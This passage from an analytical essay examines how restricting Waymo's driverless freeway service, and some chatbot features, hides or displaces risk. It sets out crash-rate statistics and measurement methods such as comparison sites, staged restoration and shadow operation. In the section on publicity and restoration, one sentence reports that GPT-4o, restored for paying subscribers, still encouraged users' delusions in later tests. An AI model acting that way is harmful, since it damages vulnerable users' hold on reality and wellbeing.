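Once the fleet in the example leaves the freeways, it drives no freeway miles and so has no freeway incidents. Its freeway incident rate could still be 30 per million miles, or it could be 3. Under the 3/n rule for incident-free operation, where n is the number of miles driven, the upper bound on the rate is infinite when n is zero.

The operator still has its old freeway data, but after a few updates that data describes software it no longer runs. The ban can also keep the operator from collecting data on problems it hasn't noticed yet. If the cars were also bad at merging in heavy traffic, the ban would hide that fault, and the operator might first discover it after restoring the service.

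This matters for Waymo because it already had little public data on its freeway driving. Waymo says it has "limited miles on freeways" and plans to report them separately once it has driven enough for a statistical comparison. Each pause delays that comparison, which would be some of the best evidence for ending a pause.

### Displacement

When people can't use a system for a task, they often do the task another way. SFist reported that during the May pause, riders couldn't take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway over the holiday weekend. They could take a Waymo on surface streets, which was slower, or go by freeway with a human driver.

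In the worked example, suppose half the freeway driving moves to streets, on routes that are 20% longer. The other half goes to human drivers, who have 10 incidents per million freeway miles. The detours add 0.12 incidents (60,000 street miles at 2 per million), and the human drivers add 0.5. This raises the total from 1.8 to 2.42, so the ban has cut incidents by about half rather than by 62.5%. The operator's records don't include the human drivers' incidents.

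The detours may matter more for deaths. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that across 50 American urban areas, human drivers' fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. If the two routes are equally long, a robotaxi on the streets needs 57% fewer fatal crashes per mile (1 − 1/2.3) than human drivers there to match a human driver on the freeway. Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers on streets, so it probably meets this threshold, but it hasn't driven enough to measure deaths separately.

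A night ban would be a harder choice. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are about two to six times the average, depending on the day and the city. Waymo estimates that over 127 million miles, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times. Of the crashes avoided, 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. If Waymo had stopped driving during those hours, its own crash count would have been lower, but there would have been 189 more injury crashes overall if all of its riders had gone with average human drivers instead. The real increase would have been smaller, since some riders would have stayed home or taken a train.

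Displacement is even harder to measure for chatbots. When xAI stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, some users presumably tried other image generators. xAI can count the requests it blocks, but it can't see what those users do on other services.

### Whether the size of a restriction reflects the risk

It would be convenient if a bigger restriction meant a bigger danger, but several other things affect its size.

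The law can determine how far a scope reduction extends. California's November order applies only within the state because the DMV has no authority elsewhere, so its limits don't show that Waymo's cars drive better in Arizona. Commerce's order against Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to shut the model off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality.

Regulators may also reduce a system's scope because a company wasn't candid with them. California halved Cruise's fleet because of how the cars drove, then suspended its driverless permits, partly because of what the company hadn't told officials. The second restriction was much larger, but the cars hadn't necessarily become more dangerous in between.

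Bad publicity can lead a company to restrict a system, and commercial interest can lead it to restore one. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people for six months after embarrassing pictures spread online. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers who missed it, although the model still encouraged delusions in later tests. The harm alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o is far worse than an inaccurate picture of a German soldier. Publicity may also have influenced the DMV in November, since Paoletto reported that a video of a Waymo trying to pass the police was popular on social media, but the DMV had good reasons to act regardless.

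A company may also give up a small part of its business quickly to protect the rest. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to Sataua, so it has a strong interest in keeping the freeway problem separate from that service.

A restriction is some evidence of risk, especially when the authority has seen incident reports that the public hasn't. The end of a restriction is usually weaker evidence that the risk has gone, because authorities have often accepted a promise or a description of a fix.

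### Waymo's crash record and the "imminent hazard"

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Through June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes in total. IIHS independently reached a similar figure using a smaller set of miles. Less than five months later, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways.

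Both can be true because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. If a car drives into a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything, it adds to Waymo's miles but not to its crashes, so the crash rate goes down slightly. The DMV acted mainly because of incidents like this.

Even a comparison that included freeways could hide a serious problem on them. Suppose freeways made up 2% of Waymo's miles and its cars had ten times as many injury crashes per mile there as on streets (both numbers are invented). Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.79 injury crashes per million miles, which would still be 79% lower than the rate for human drivers.

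Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. It uses a separate safety case for that before it releases each new configuration. The crash record is a weak argument for letting the cars back onto freeways, but a good one against taking them off city streets, where their riders would mostly end up with human drivers who crash more.

The record is also too limited to support conclusions about deaths. Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher of self-driving safety, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet."

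Bryan Reimer, an MIT research scientist who studies automated vehicles, raised a broader objection, telling Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the technology may be different today than when it drove many of those miles. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers, not just somewhat better, to expand.

Waymo responds to the point about software by saying that its fleet has grown so quickly that recent driving makes up a large part of the total miles. It adds that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few for precise comparisons, and that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, such as automatic brakes from several manufacturers.

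The first point is partly right. About a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. The average also seems to have stayed about the same through many updates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82% over 38 times as many miles, although Waymo has refined its method since then. If updates often made the cars much worse on streets, the advantage should have shrunk.

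But Reimer's objection is much stronger for freeways. Waymo's published record ends on June 30, one day after the company finished installing the software meant to fix the construction problem. The record therefore contains almost no data on how that software performed, and none on any later version running in November.

### The case for restricting without measuring

A regulator could fairly reply that a restriction is meant to limit harm and doesn't have to measure anything. When cars keep driving into places where people are working, the DMV can act without knowing whether this happens at one closure in 100 or one in 10,000. Leaving half the cars on the freeways as a comparison group would also be wrong. A restriction that prevents a death has succeeded, even if nobody can prove that it did.

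This argument holds for imposing a restriction, but someone also has to decide when to lift it. If the restriction produces no information, the regulator has only the company's description of its fix, which wasn't enough in June. Collecting that information also needn't put anyone at risk, because the company can get much of it from its logs or from cars with a person at the wheel.

### How to measure risk during a restriction

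The simplest method is to report incidents and exposure separately for each condition, so that readers don't mistake a lower overall rate for better driving. In the worked example, the report would give two incidents per million street miles both before and after the ban, and no current figure for freeways.

US companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders often have to estimate the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorted 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 by city and software version. It then divided Waymo's total mileage among four cities in proportion to each city's share of all miles through December 2025. This gave Austin an estimated 7.3 million miles and about ten crashes per million miles, the highest rate of the four.

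But Waymo's later figures imply that Austin's share nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, from 6.3% to about 11%. If the 2026 shares applied to the whole period, Austin's rate would be about six per million, and San Francisco's would be the highest, at seven. The true figures are probably somewhere in between, so better mileage data could easily change which city looks most dangerous.

Fine categories also leave few incidents in each. Four cities, three software versions and five quarters make up to 60 groups, with an average of 11 crashes each. More frequent events, such as hard braking, can help. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes a pair of freeway ramps in California with more than 80 crashes in ten years, where drivers brake hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. Even there, only about eight crashes happen a year, so hard braking would reveal the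 danger much sooner. As with other near misses, the ratio of hard braking to crashes may be different for a robotaxi than for a human driver.

When there is no mileage data, researchers can compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. If one type of crash falls faster than the rest, its share goes down. The comparison can show where a system is relatively weak, but not whether it has become safer overall, because the shares stay the same if every type of crash doubles.

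An operator can also leave the service unchanged at comparison sites and see whether incidents fall there too. It should compare changes in incident rates rather than the rates themselves, because places differ widely. According to Waymo, human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. If the operator restricted the site with the worst month, comparison sites correct for regression to the mean only if they had an equally bad month. Alternatively, the operator can choose at random which sites to restrict.

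In November, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, which left it with no comparison sites. It told Paoletto the pause was to "evaluate our performance". Pausing everywhere was sensible for safety, since the fault was unlikely to exist only in California, but Waymo now has to evaluate its freeway performance without any driverless freeway trips.

An operator can stagger restoration, returning service to one place at a time, ideally in random order, and compare the places that have it back with those still waiting. This can reveal displacement, for example if total injuries on a route fall when robotaxis return. But robotaxis make up so little of the traffic that the effect would usually be too small to detect. The method suits a chatbot much better, because the operator can restore a feature to a random half of its accounts and have thousands of people in each group within a day.

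The steps in a staged restoration are also too short to reveal rare failures. Before the June repair, Waymo's vehicles entered freeway closures on roughly one occasion every 60 days across the fleet. If the company restored one of four equally busy cities for two weeks, even the unrepaired software would have a 94% chance of no closure entries (e^(−14/240)). Later cities would probably also get newer software, so a difference between cities could reflect the update.

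In shadow operation, the restricted system runs without being in control. An employee could drive a Waymo past a freeway closure while the software computes what it would have done, and engineers would count how often it planned to enter the closed lane. This is safe and gives data on the situation that the restriction has removed. But the test is most reliable for the software's first decision, because later events depend on what the car actually did. If the software would have changed lanes a quarter of a mile earlier, the car would have reached the cones in a different position, and other drivers would have reacted to the lane change. Chatbots have the same problem, because a user's second message depends on the first answer.

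Supervised testing lets the software carry out its own decisions, so engineers can also see what happens next. But the evidence is incomplete where the danger is greatest, because a good supervisor takes over before anyone can be sure that the car would have entered the closure. Counting every takeover as a failure overestimates the failure rate, and leaving out the doubtful cases underestimates it, so engineers should report both estimates.

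Waymo also chooses where its test cars drive. A regulator could reduce this problem by picking closures at random from the road agencies' schedules and having Waymo drive through them. The schedules don't include emergency closures, so Waymo would probably have to stage those.
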